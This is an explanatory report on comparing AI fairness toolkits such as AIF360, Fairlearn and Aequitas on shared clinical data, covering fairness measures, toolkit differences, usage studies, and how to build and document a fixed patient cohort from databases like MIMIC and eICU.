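# Comparing fairness toolkits on shared clinical data

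## What fairness toolkits do and why to compare them

A fairness toolkit is a software package that measures how a predictive model treats different groups of people. Many toolkits also include methods for reducing the differences they measure. Three of the best known are open-source Python packages: AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) from IBM, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and Aequitas, which began at the University of Chicago. Their early examples came mostly from lending, hiring and criminal justice, but developers now also apply them to clinical models, such as those that estimate how long a patient will stay in hospital. Comparing toolkits on shared clinical data means running them on the same patients and the same model, then tracing the source of any difference in the results.

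Suppose a hospital has a model that flags patients at high risk of dying during their stay. An analyst wants to know whether the model works equally well for two groups of patients and runs its predictions through two packages. AIF360's "average odds difference" is 0, which looks like no disparity, but Fairlearn's "equalized odds difference" is 0.10 on the same predictions. Both values are correct. AIF360 averages the gaps between the groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, which here point in opposite directions and cancel out, while Fairlearn by default reports the larger gap. An analyst who ran only the AIF360 measure would have reported no disparity.

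### The measures

Toolkits build most of their measures from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts patients by what the model predicted and what then happened. Suppose the hospital's model produced the counts below for two groups of patients, separated by a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. Group A is the reference group, against which the analyst compares the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
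|---|---|---|
| Died, flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 70 |
| Died, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 30 |
| Survived, flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 80 |
| Survived, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 320 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 500 |

Three rates follow directly:

- Selection rate = (TP + FP) / all patients. This is the share of a group that the model flags: 17% in group A and 30% in group B.
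- True positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of patients who died whom the model had flagged: 80% in A and 70% in B.
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of survivors whom the model flagged: 10% in A and 20% in B.

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these quantities to match across groups. In the formulas, Y is the outcome (1 for death), Ŷ is the model's flag, S is its risk score and G is the patient's group.

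Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The example model's selection rates differ by 13 percentage points. Demographic parity can be an odd requirement for a mortality model. One in five patients in group B died, and a model that flagged only 17% of the group, to match group A, would raise 85 flags for 100 deaths.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 0 and y = 1. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. In the example, both rates differ by 10 points between the groups, so neither criterion is met. AIF360's average odds difference is the mean of the two signed gaps, ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.80)] = 0.

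Calibration concerns the risk score behind the flag. A model is calibrated in every group if P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for each score s and group g, so that among patients given a 30% risk, about 30% die in each group. The counts above cannot show whether the model is calibrated, because a confusion matrix does not include the scores. They do give a cruder related measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is TP / (TP + FP), or the share of flagged patients who died. It is 47% in both groups.

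*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) sorts these criteria into three families. Independence, which includes demographic parity, requires predictions to be unrelated to group. Separation, which includes equalized odds, requires predictions to be unrelated to group among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency, which includes calibration, requires the true outcome to be unrelated to group among people with the same prediction.

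A model can therefore look fair by one family and unfair by another, and often no amount of extra work will fix that. The definitions imply

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR,

where p is the share of the group that has the outcome. If two groups have different death rates, a model with the same PPV and the same TPR in both must have different false positive rates. In the example p is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, so equal PPV and equal TPR would leave group B with an FPR 2.25 times as high. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores: calibration and equal error rates cannot hold together unless the outcome rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Death rates differ by age in almost any hospital, so the choice of measure is partly a choice of verdict.

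Three kinds of mitigation methods try to shrink the gaps between groups. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some patients more weight. In-processing changes how the model is trained, for instance by limiting how far the groups' error rates may diverge. Post-processing changes the trained model's predictions without changing the model, for instance by setting a separate risk threshold for each group.

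### AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas

AIF360 is the broadest of the three. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a first release with more than 71 bias measures and nine mitigation algorithms, which cover all three kinds of mitigation. The measures include demographic parity (as a difference and as a ratio), the average odds difference, the true positive rate difference, and measures of whether the model treats similar individuals alike.

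Before an audit, the user has to load the patient table into one of the package's own dataset objects and declare the label column, the protected attributes, the "privileged" value of each attribute (the reference group) and the "favorable" value of the label. The audit then takes two of these objects, one with the true labels and one with the predicted labels.

Choosing the favorable label takes some thought in a hospital. Bellamy and colleagues define it as a label that gives the person an advantage, such as receiving a loan. Death is not an advantage, but being flagged as at risk of death may well be if the flag brings a senior doctor to the bedside. AIF360 treats the favorable label as the positive class, so the analyst's choice determines whether the true positive rate describes the patients who died or those who survived.

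Fairlearn requires less input. Its main tool, MetricFrame, takes one or more performance measures and three columns of data: true outcomes, predictions and the sensitive feature (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023). The user does not have to name a reference group. MetricFrame computes each measure separately for each group and can report differences or ratios between groups. Fairlearn also has ready-made functions that return a single number for the departure from demographic parity or equalized odds.

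Fairlearn also has all three kinds of mitigation method. CorrelationRemover, a pre-processing method, removes linear correlation between the input features and the protected attribute. ExponentiatedGradient, an in-processing method, retrains an ordinary learning algorithm under a fairness constraint. ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing method, takes an existing model and sets a separate cut-off for each group.

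Weerts and colleagues are also more cautious than most toolkit makers about what software can do. They write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system and that an assessment may end with advice not to deploy it. They distinguish two kinds of harm, both of which apply in medicine. An allocation harm occurs when a system distributes resources unequally, for example when a model that picks patients for a care-management program selects fewer Black patients than white patients of similar health. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group.

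Aequitas started in 2018 as an auditing package. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that adds 15 methods, covering pre-, in- and post-processing as well as ordinary classifiers. The extension also runs whole experiments: it splits the data, searches for good settings, trains the models and plots fairness against performance. An audit needs a table with columns for score, label and group, and the user may name a reference group. Aequitas computes all its group measures from the confusion matrix.

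Older comparisons can mislead on this point. Das and colleagues, who published in 2025, still list Aequitas as a package that only detects bias.

| Toolkit | What it measures | What it can change | What an audit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Group and individual measures, for datasets and for models | Data, training or predictions | Two dataset objects, with a privileged group and a favorable label declared |
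| Fairlearn | Any performance measure by group, plus single-number parity measures | Data, training or predictions | True outcomes, predictions and a sensitive feature |
| Aequitas | Confusion-matrix measures by group, and disparities against a reference | Data, training or predictions, since Aequitas Flow | A table of scores, labels and groups |

Jesus and colleagues, who offer a free alternative, criticize AIF360 and Fairlearn for having no built-in pipeline for experiments, so users need other packages for basic tasks such as splitting data and tuning. They also found that classes within the same package behave inconsistently. In AIF360's DisparateImpactRemover, a pre-processing method, most of the functions that the class should inherit do not exist. These criticisms matter for any comparison because if users have to write their own code around each toolkit, two teams using the same toolkit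 may be running quite different software.

### Shared code, versions and smaller tools

The toolkits are not fully independent. AIF360 added two in-processing methods, exponentiated gradient and grid search, in March 2021. SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.4.0 Release Notes* (2021) list them under "Algorithms from fairlearn". Researchers would therefore learn little from finding that AIF360 and Fairlearn agree on exponentiated gradient.

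For other methods, each package has its own implementation of the same published idea. Both have a post-processing method for equalized odds based on a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, and both have a form of adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's output. Fairlearn added a third in version 0.13.0, a 2013 method for learning a "fair representation" of the data, which AIF360 already offered. Comparing the packages is most informative for these shared methods.

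Fairlearn is maintained much more actively than AIF360. The *aif360* page on piwheels, a site that tracks Python packages, dates version 0.6.1 to 8 April 2024, and that version was still the newest on PyPI, the main public package index, in October 2026. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which monitors open-source repositories, showed that AIF360 had 210 open issues and that nobody had pushed code to it for nine months. piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists version 0.13.0 in October 2025 and 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026.

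New toolkit releases can fix bugs but also make an audit harder to repeat. The release notes for Fairlearn *v0.14.0* include a fix to how the new fair-representation method handles degenerate values of the protected attribute, and the release drops support for Python 3.9 and adds support for 3.13. A hospital that upgrades halfway through a study may change its results without changing its model. Several AIF360 methods, including adversarial debiasing and the disparate impact remover, do not run after a standard installation. Trusted-AI, which hosts the code, lists separate options for installing the extra packages they need. The versions of those packages also belong in the study record.

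Hospital statisticians often work in R instead of Python. AIF360 is available in both languages and is intended for fields including healthcare, according to ADR Association's *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* page. R also has its own fairness packages, such as fairmodels and mlr3fairness.

A few fairness toolkits are designed for health data, including FairMLHealth, FairLogue and FairSelect. The FairMLHealth tutorial uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. It keeps patients aged 65 and over from a sample of 10,000 records, which leaves 4,818 observations with 648 input features. The tutorial's model predicts whether a stay will be longer than average, and the tutorial checks whether using those predictions to allocate an imagined counseling service would be fair. FairMLHealth's code imports AIF360's measures and parts of it need Fairlearn, so a hospital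 that ran FairMLHealth alongside AIF360 would not get two independent assessments.

### How people use them

Two studies of public GitHub code, both with data from March 2025, are the best evidence of how people use fairness toolkits. Das and colleagues searched for 13 fairness libraries, found 1,885 candidate repositories, and confirmed that 204 of them called one of the libraries. About 71% were tutorials, coursework or other exploration. The remaining 60 were for real-world tasks, some of them medical. One used Aequitas to check a model that predicts which HIV patients will stay in care, and another used it to check hospital-stay predictions by race and gender.

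About 83% of those 60 projects relied on basic components, such as counts of false positives, rather than the fairness measures featured in the toolkits' documentation. About 17% called a group fairness measure directly, and none measured fairness for individuals or for subgroups such as older Black women. Das and colleagues also read 4,212 issue reports and comments on the libraries' pages, and concluded that users often do not know how to apply the tools or check the results after mitigation.

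In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues applied a stricter filter. They sorted 1,096 repositories by hand, removed copies and teaching material, and ended with 20 projects that were building an actual model. Five of the 20 are labeled as healthcare. They then counted every call to a fairness toolkit in the latest version of the code and found 106, of which 99 were for measurement and seven were for reducing a disparity. Two modules, Fairlearn's metrics and AIF360's scikit-learn-style metrics, accounted for 77 of the calls.

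The projects' histories support the same conclusion. Projects typically added measurement code early and kept it for a median of about 620 days with hardly any changes, a pattern that Cannavale and colleagues call "set-and-forget". Only four projects added mitigation code, usually a year or two later, and they kept it for a median of 140 days.

These numbers are small, and the search missed calls that went through a renamed import. Hospitals also rarely publish their production code, so neither study can show what happens inside a health system. Still, the public code suggests that hardly anyone checks one toolkit's results against another's. Cannavale and colleagues found only one project that used more than one toolkit, a healthcare proof of concept with three commits.

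In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed software practitioners and found two main drivers of fairness toolkit adoption, habit and the belief that a toolkit will improve their work. Habit also predicted actual use, which would fit with code going 620 days without being revisited.

The closest look at people working with the toolkits comes from *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, in which Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners use AIF360 and Fairlearn for the first time while building a model to direct tutoring to students. Both packages have changed since, and Fairlearn's developers have dropped the dashboard that several participants liked, so the remarks about screens and menus are out of date.

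The habits that Deng and colleagues saw may be less outdated. Seven participants first set up the task as predicting a number, but five of them switched to predicting a category once they saw that the toolkits supported this better. Most copied code from the packages' examples. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring sensitive features, although other columns can still act as proxies for them.

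Clinical outcomes can also be reduced to binary labels to suit a toolkit. In the FairMLHealth tutorial, the model predicts only whether a patient's length of stay exceeds the mean, rather than the number of days. There may be good reasons to split the outcome there, but that is a clinical decision and should not be made for a package's convenience.

### Why compare packages

Toolkits are worth comparing head to head because each bundles definitions, algorithms and default settings, and the evidence on use suggests that many people accept these unchanged. In the invented hospital, one default (whether to average the gaps or report the largest) was enough to turn a failure into a pass. Toolkits have similar defaults for the reference group, the label treated as positive, and how a mitigation method is tuned when the user gives no instructions.

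Published studies do not show which toolkit suits a hospital, because they seldom keep other factors constant. One team reports on AIF360 with intensive-care data and another on Fairlearn with insurance claims, each using its own model, groups and fairness measure. If the first team reports a smaller gap between groups, the cause could be the toolkit, the method, the patients or chance. Researchers can hope to separate these causes only if they test the toolkits on a shared cohort, meaning one set of patients chosen by stated rules.

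A hospital has to install a toolkit, and its staff have little time. In a survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The hospital may well keep the first package its analyst learns.

Neither the 2024 US federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act nor the European Union's 2024 AI Act names a fairness measure, a numerical limit or a package, so they leave the choice of toolkit open. The US rule required health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use attributes such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, wrote in late November that US federal requirements are narrowing, so a hospital should confirm which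 duties still apply. The AI Act puts the main burden on suppliers, who must examine the data behind high-risk systems for possible bias. Its duties take effect in stages, so the date for a given medical product also needs checking.

### The objection that methods should be compared

Some researchers would call comparing toolkits misdirected. Exponentiated gradient and reweighing are algorithms with published definitions. If one reduces a disparity in sepsis alerts and the other does not, the finding concerns the algorithms and should hold in any correct implementation. On this view, a ranking of packages mixes up good algorithms and bad default settings, and it goes out of date with the next release. The objection is stronger for exponentiated gradient because AIF360 uses Fairlearn's code for it, so a comparison of the two packages partly tests the same code twice.

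A report that "Fairlearn beat AIF360" is not evidence about either package if one ran a post-processing method and the other a pre-processing method. Anyone who wants to know which method works best should compare the methods directly, preferably inside a single code base.

But users apply a method only through a software package. A hospital analyst who uses the equalized odds method from the 2016 paper runs a particular version of a function, with the settings its programmers chose, on data in the format it accepts. Two teams of programmers can implement the same paper but handle ties, missing groups or random numbers differently, and patients are subject to those choices as well as to the method. The practitioners who changed their task to suit the toolkit show that a toolkit can influence an analysis before any algorithm runs.

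A comparison can satisfy both sides if it separates the package's own effect on results from other causes of difference. This report calls that effect an implementation difference, meaning a difference in results that remains when the data, the base model (the model before any mitigation), the method and the measure are the same and only the software changes. If this difference is negligible, the objectors are correct and hospitals can choose a toolkit on convenience and upkeep. If it is large, a result published for a method in one package cannot be assumed to hold in another without a new test.

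No published study appears to have run one method through several toolkits on the same clinical cohort, with everything else fixed, to measure how much the implementation changes the results. For now, the size of that difference in medicine can only be inferred.

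## Choosing and fixing the shared patient cohort

To isolate differences in how toolkits are implemented, researchers have to give every toolkit the same patients, outcomes and groups. They settle these when they build the cohort, through choices ranging from which database to use to how to split patients into training and test sets. Each choice can widen, shrink or reverse a gap between groups before any toolkit runs.

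### The candidate databases

Most research on clinical fairness uses public data. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covered 467 studies, 308 of which used only public datasets. The most common source for tables of patient data was MIMIC, a family of databases from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

| Source | Patients | Setting | Access | Main weaknesses |
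|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | More than 40,000 | Intensive care, one hospital, 2001–2012 | Individual approval | Old data from a single site |
| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | 364,627, of whom 65,366 had an intensive-care stay | Emergency and intensive care, same hospital, 2008–2022 | Individual approval | Single site; contents change between versions |
| eICU | 139,367 | Intensive care, 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | Individual approval | Short period; gaps differ by hospital |
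| All of Us, version 9 | 747,028, of whom over 481,000 have health records | Volunteers across the US | Registered researchers, inside an online workbench | Volunteers may differ from hospital patients |
| UCI heart disease | 303 in the most widely used file | Heart patients in Cleveland | Open download | Far too small for most group comparisons |

MIMIC-IV offers the most detail on a single hospital, but its contents have changed substantially between versions. According to the release notes in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), version 2.1 removed 15,748 patients to keep as a private test set, and version 2.2 changed which patients were withheld. Version 3.0 added stays from 2020 to 2022, during the pandemic, and accidentally changed the codes of some laboratory tests, an error that version 3.1 corrected. Readers therefore need the version number to know which patients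 a study used.

The two MIMIC databases overlap in 2008–2012, so MIMIC-IV is a poor independent check on a model trained on MIMIC-III. eICU is a better one. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) note in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* that the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data does not take part in the remote-monitoring program that supplies eICU's. However, only 152 of eICU's 208 hospitals have any data on drug infusions. An analyst who required infusion data would lose the other 56, along with much of any group that those hospitals mainly serve.

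All of Us, a research program of the US National Institutes of Health, has the widest mix of people. Its *CDRv9 Data Characterization Report* lists 747,028 participants, and its *Our Largest Genomic Dataset* reports that more than 645,000 of them, about 86%, come from backgrounds underrepresented in biomedical research, a category broader than race. The participants are volunteers rather than consecutive admissions, so their rates of illness may not match those of any hospital.

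The small disease datasets remain popular because anyone can download them. Liu and colleagues counted eight fairness studies that used the UCI heart disease data. These files are useful for checking that code runs, but a test set drawn from 303 patients may contain very few women with heart disease. One changed prediction would then move their true positive rate by several percentage points.

### Access terms and cohort recipes

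MIMIC and eICU are free, but every user needs individual approval from PhysioNet, the platform that hosts them. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* explains that applicants submit details about themselves and their research, complete a training course, and typically wait one to two weeks. Users may not share the data within a team or a class. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) extends this ban to online AI services that would receive or keep the records. According to its *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), PhysioNet also blocks users in China, Russia and several other countries from certain datasets under a US Justice Department rule.

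Access terms may influence which data people choose. In *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning*, Hochheiser, Klug and colleagues describe a 2024 event at which five teams looked for bias in an intensive-care severity score. The organizers offered three datasets, and no team chose the eICU data, which required PhysioNet credentials. The paper gives no reason, but the event lasted less than two days, which may have left too little time to get credentials.

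All of Us' *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* forbids users to remove participant-level data from the program's online workbench, so the toolkits have to run there. It also generally forbids publishing a count that covers fewer than 20 people. A fairness audit produces four counts for each group, and any of them may fall below that limit. In the previous section's invented hospital, 20 patients in group A died without being flagged. If there had been 19, the researchers could not have published the full confusion matrix. All of Us' *How to comply with the Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* suggests merging groups to raise the counts, but this could hide the disparity that the audit is meant to find.

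Researchers therefore cannot post a MIMIC cohort on a public website. Johnson and colleagues ask them to treat derived datasets as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the original agreement. Alternatively, researchers can publish the code that builds the cohort. PhysioNet's license already requires them to put the code used in their publications in an open repository.

ECGBench, a benchmark of heart tracings, shows how researchers can use the same patient split without publishing restricted data. It covers 800,035 tracings from 161,352 people in a MIMIC-IV collection. It does not include a list of who belongs in the training and test sets, because even a list of identifiers comes from restricted data. Instead, it provides a procedure that each approved user runs locally to generate the split.

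A toolkit benchmark could do the same for the whole cohort. Each team would download the stated version of the database and run the published code, which selects the patients, cleans the records and assigns the test set. The team would then compare its row counts with the published ones, and could also compare a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Some of the groundwork exists. *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC-IV* describes a modular pipeline by Gupta and colleagues that standardizes how cohorts are built and missing values are filled.

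### Inclusion rules and prediction time

Two published cohorts, both used to predict death in hospital from MIMIC data, show how much the inclusion rules matter. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, rebuilt a widely used MIMIC-III benchmark that covers patients aged 18 and over whose intensive-care stay lasted more than 48 hours. The benchmark excludes hospital admissions with more than one intensive-care stay. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, included patients aged 15 and over and kept only each patient's first known stay, provided it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. This left 45,768 stays, or 43,005 after they also required at least 24 hours of records.

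A patient who died after 30 hours could enter only the second cohort, and one who stayed 15 days could enter only the first. Such rules rarely affect all groups equally. In the MIMIC-III cohort, 1,480 Black patients had 2,016 stays and 12,851 White patients had 15,043. Keeping one stay per person would remove 27% of the Black patients' stays but only 15% of the White patients'. If the model is less accurate on return visits, that rule would narrow the measured gap between the two groups.

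The prediction time is when the model gives its risk estimate, which was 48 hours after admission in the first cohort and 24 hours in the second. The predictors must exclude everything that staff recorded later. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, warn that follow-up times, later measurements and treatment variables can leak the outcome into the model, which inflates its measured performance and makes the audit misleading. They propose a pipeline that checks for leakage before any fairness method runs, and they do not find such a check in Fairlearn or AIF360.

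Leakage may also favor one group. If nurses chart the last hours of one group of patients more closely, a model that uses those hours will predict that group's deaths more accurately. Some researchers drop the final six hours before death for this reason. Meng and colleagues did not, because 96% of the patients who died had more than 30 hours of measurements before death.

### Outcomes and biased labels

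In-hospital death is an imperfect outcome to predict because it depends partly on where people die, even though doctors rarely disagree about death itself. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* lists among its limitations that patients who receive comfort care only may leave for a hospice and be counted as survivors. If families in one group choose hospice more often, that group's recorded death rate falls, and a correct high-risk flag for a patient who dies in hospice is counted as a false positive.

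Counting deaths after discharge avoids that problem but may create another. When MIMIC-IV added state death records in version 2.0, the number of intensive-care patients with a known date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. Johnson and colleagues matched patients to those records by name, date of birth and social security number. Patients without a social security number, such as some immigrants, may be harder to match, which would leave more of their deaths out of the data.

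Diagnoses are even more vulnerable. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. In each group, a model flags 80 of the patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Now suppose doctors diagnose all the cases in group A but only 60 of those in group B, and whether they miss a case is independent of whether the model flags it.

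The 40 missed cases are recorded as patients without sepsis, and the model flagged 32 of them. Group B's measured false positive rate becomes 122 / 940, or 13%. Its positive predictive value falls to 48 / 170, or 28%, compared with 47% in group A. AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas would all report a disparity that does not exist.

The same kind of error can hide a real disparity. If the model flags only 60 of group B's 100 cases, and the doctors miss the other 40, the measured true positive rate is 100% when the real one is 60%. A mitigation method that equalizes the measured rates might then make the model less sensitive in group B, where it already misses the most patients.

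Comparing toolkits cannot expose bias in the outcome labels, because all the toolkits use the same labels. In the best-known medical example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a commercial algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs. US health care spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as less needy. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing an outcome that hospitals record in the same way for everyone, or by having clinicians review a sample of charts from each group.

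### Predictors and missing data

Predictors can mean different things in different groups. Liu and colleagues give the example of the MELD score, which uses creatinine, a marker of kidney function, to help rank liver transplant candidates. Women usually have lower creatinine than men, so the score tends to underestimate their kidney problems. Researchers also have to decide whether to include the protected attribute itself as a predictor, but only 62 of the 467 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed said explicitly whether they did.

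Missing values are common in hospital data because staff order tests only when they have a reason to. In the MIMIC-III cohort, Röösli and colleagues found no capillary refill reading in 98% of stays and no height in 81%. The pattern also varied between hospitals, with no respiratory rate recorded in 1% of the MIMIC stays but 14% of those in a comparable Stanford cohort.

The simplest way to handle missing data is to drop incomplete records, but this can remove most of a cohort. *RGX Ensemble Model for Advanced Prediction of Mortality Outcomes in Stroke Patients* reports that screening for missing data reduced a MIMIC-III stroke cohort from 2,513 patients to 590.

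Dropping records can also create a disparity. In the invented hospital, the model's false positive rate was 10% in group A and 20% in group B, where it flagged 80 of 400 survivors. Suppose 150 of group B's unflagged survivors never had a certain blood test because they looked well. If the analyst drops them, the false positive rate in group B rises to 32% (80 of 250). The gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 22, although the model's predictions are the same.

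Researchers should clean the data once, before loading them into any toolkit, because the packages treat raw data differently. AIF360's standard dataset class deletes rows with missing values and prints a warning. Aequitas's preparation step can cut a numeric attribute such as age into quartiles, whereas Fairlearn leaves the choice of age bands to the user. If each package prepared its own copy of the data, the three audits would cover different patients in different groups, and the resulting discrepancies would look like differences in implementation.

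Meng and colleagues' procedure for handling missing values is a reasonable one to follow. They filled gaps with the patient's own earlier or later readings from the same 24 hours. Where a patient had no reading at all, they used the training-set average, so that no information leaked from the test set. Using later readings is safe only because the model predicts at the end of the 24 hours. An average can still be a poor estimate for a small group, so researchers should also report how many values they filled in for each group. At Hochheiser and colleagues' event, three of the five teams examined missing data and two listed it as a possible source of bias.

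### Coding the groups

The race and ethnicity data in these databases come from forms and conversations, and researchers then sort the answers into fewer categories. Röösli and colleagues used five categories. They coded patients as Asian or Black whether or not they were Hispanic, coded all other patients of Hispanic origin as Hispanic, and limited White to non-Hispanic patients. If they had applied the Hispanic category first, Asian and Black patients of Hispanic origin would have been coded as Hispanic instead.

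Röösli and colleagues' fifth category, Other, shows how a leftover group can distort results. It holds 2,909 of the MIMIC-III stays and has the highest death rate, 18.7%. They describe it as covering races such as American Indian and Pacific Islander. But they sorted every patient into one of five groups, none for unknown race, so Other probably also includes patients whose race nobody recorded. Some of those patients may have been too ill to answer.

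Merging racial groups hides more of the differences between them. AIF360's group measures compare a privileged group with an unprivileged one, so an analyst with five racial groups has to merge some or compare them in pairs. In the MIMIC-III cohort, the death rates were 8.1% for Hispanic, 9.2% for Black, 12.9% for White and 13.8% for Asian patients. Combining everyone who is not White gives a rate of about 14%, only one percentage point above the White rate. The combined rate hides the low rates of Black and Hispanic patients, mostly because the group labeled Other has a higher death rate.

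Death rates influence fairness measures. Meng and colleagues found that models tended to rank risk less accurately in groups with higher death rates. The safest course is to keep the original categories in the cohort, add one binary column for each planned comparison, and give every toolkit the same columns.

Some hospitals do not record the protected attribute and may try to infer it, for example from surnames and addresses. The most detailed test of how this affects bias mitigation is Wang and Singh's *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), which used 7,214 criminal-justice records, 30,000 credit-card records and the posts of 736 politicians, but no clinical data. In the first two datasets, they flipped the recorded race or gender of randomly chosen people to simulate 11 levels of accuracy, from 0% to 100%, and varied which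 group had more errors. For the politicians, they used three existing models that infer gender from posts, with balanced accuracies of 72% to 77%.

Wang and Singh then applied six mitigation methods using the inferred attribute and measured fairness using the true one. They divided the lower selection rate by the higher, so a ratio of 1 means demographic parity, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 0.8. Without mitigation, the ratio for the politicians' dataset was 0.52.

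| Mitigation method | True gender | Inferred gender (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.90 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Reweighing | 0.91 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.84 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.86 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.89 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Threshold optimizer | 0.94 | 0.70–0.71 |

Every method helped even with inferred gender, and Wang and Singh recommend using an inferred attribute only if it is at least 75% accurate. That threshold seems lenient for a hospital, since all six methods passed the 0.8 rule with true gender but failed it with inferred gender. The study also covers only two-valued attributes and doesn't cover equalized odds, which matters more for many clinical models.

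Errors in the protected attribute can also change which method ranks first. The threshold optimizer ranked first with true gender but not with inferred gender. Across the three datasets, it was among the methods most sensitive to these errors, while the disparate impact remover was the least sensitive. A team comparing one toolkit's threshold optimizer with another's disparate impact remover could therefore mistake the effect of poor attribute data for a weakness in the first toolkit.

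### The split and the second hospital

Researchers should assign whole patients, rather than individual stays, to the training and test sets. Otherwise the same person may appear in both, which would inflate the results for groups with more repeat visits. ECGBench checked that none of the 161,352 people in its data appeared in more than one split. Splitting by date is harder in MIMIC-IV, which shifts each patient's dates at random and reveals only a three-year period. eICU allows a stronger test, in which researchers keep whole hospitals out of training.

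Even a careful split within one hospital cannot show whether a disparity would appear elsewhere. Röösli and colleagues tested this with the MIMIC-III benchmark model, a neural network that reads 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from the first 48 hours of a stay. They repeated the original test in Boston, ran the same model on 6,407 stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019, and then retrained it on Stanford data. In the results below, AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived.

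| Test | AUROC | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested in Boston | 0.86 | 26% |
| Trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | 0.83 | 19% |
| Trained and tested at Stanford | 0.87 | 18% |

AUROC held up fairly well, but at the benchmark's cut-off of 50% risk the model missed about four in five deaths at Stanford. Calibration also worsened. The Boston model predicted an average risk of 7.0% for Stanford patients, but 10.2% of them died.

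The group results changed with the hospital too. In Boston, predictions were worse for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for privately insured patients, although the two groups had almost the same death rate. This difference nearly disappeared when the Boston model was used at Stanford, but returned after retraining. Predictions were worse for Black patients than for White patients in all three tests. That consistency is suggestive, but the Stanford cohort had only 354 stays by Black patients, with about 33 deaths, and the retrained model was tested on only some of those stays.

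The experiment is now dated, since its Boston records end in 2012, and both hospitals are affluent teaching centers. Later multi-site work gives its finding some support but is not conclusive. Five teams in Hochheiser and colleagues' study examined a severity score that came from eICU and a database of more than 60,000 admissions in Australia and New Zealand. Two teams raised concerns about differences in performance between hospital settings, though no team found clear evidence of bias in its day and a half of work. A toolkit comparison should therefore use at least two cohorts from unrelated hospitals and apply the same rules to each.

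### What to freeze and publish

The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus from 2024, cover how to document health datasets and how to use them. They ask dataset makers to describe who is in the data, who may be missing and how the data came to record attributes such as race. A toolkit comparison needs the same information, plus enough detail for another team to rebuild the exact input. Before the first toolkit runs, researchers should fix the following and, where the access terms allow, publish it:

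- the database, its full version number and the code that builds the cohort, with the versions of all software packages
- the number of patients and outcomes in each group after every exclusion
- the prediction time and the latest time at which a predictor may come from the record
- the definition and source of the outcome, with any evidence that hospitals record it differently between groups
- the list of predictors, including whether it contains protected attributes
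- the share of missing values for each predictor in each group, and the rule for filling them
- the original group labels, the rule that maps them to the final groups, and the reference group
- for an inferred attribute, the method and its accuracy in each group
- the rule or random seed that assigns patients to training and test sets, with the counts of groups and outcomes in each
- a checksum of the finished table, which every toolkit then receives unchanged

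## Auditing the same predictions with different toolkits

The simplest way to compare toolkits on a fixed cohort is to leave mitigation out. Researchers run the base model once on the test patients and save each patient's true outcome, risk score and group, along with whether the model flagged the patient. Because every toolkit then audits the same file, any disagreement must come from the metrics the toolkits calculate or the criteria they apply to the results.

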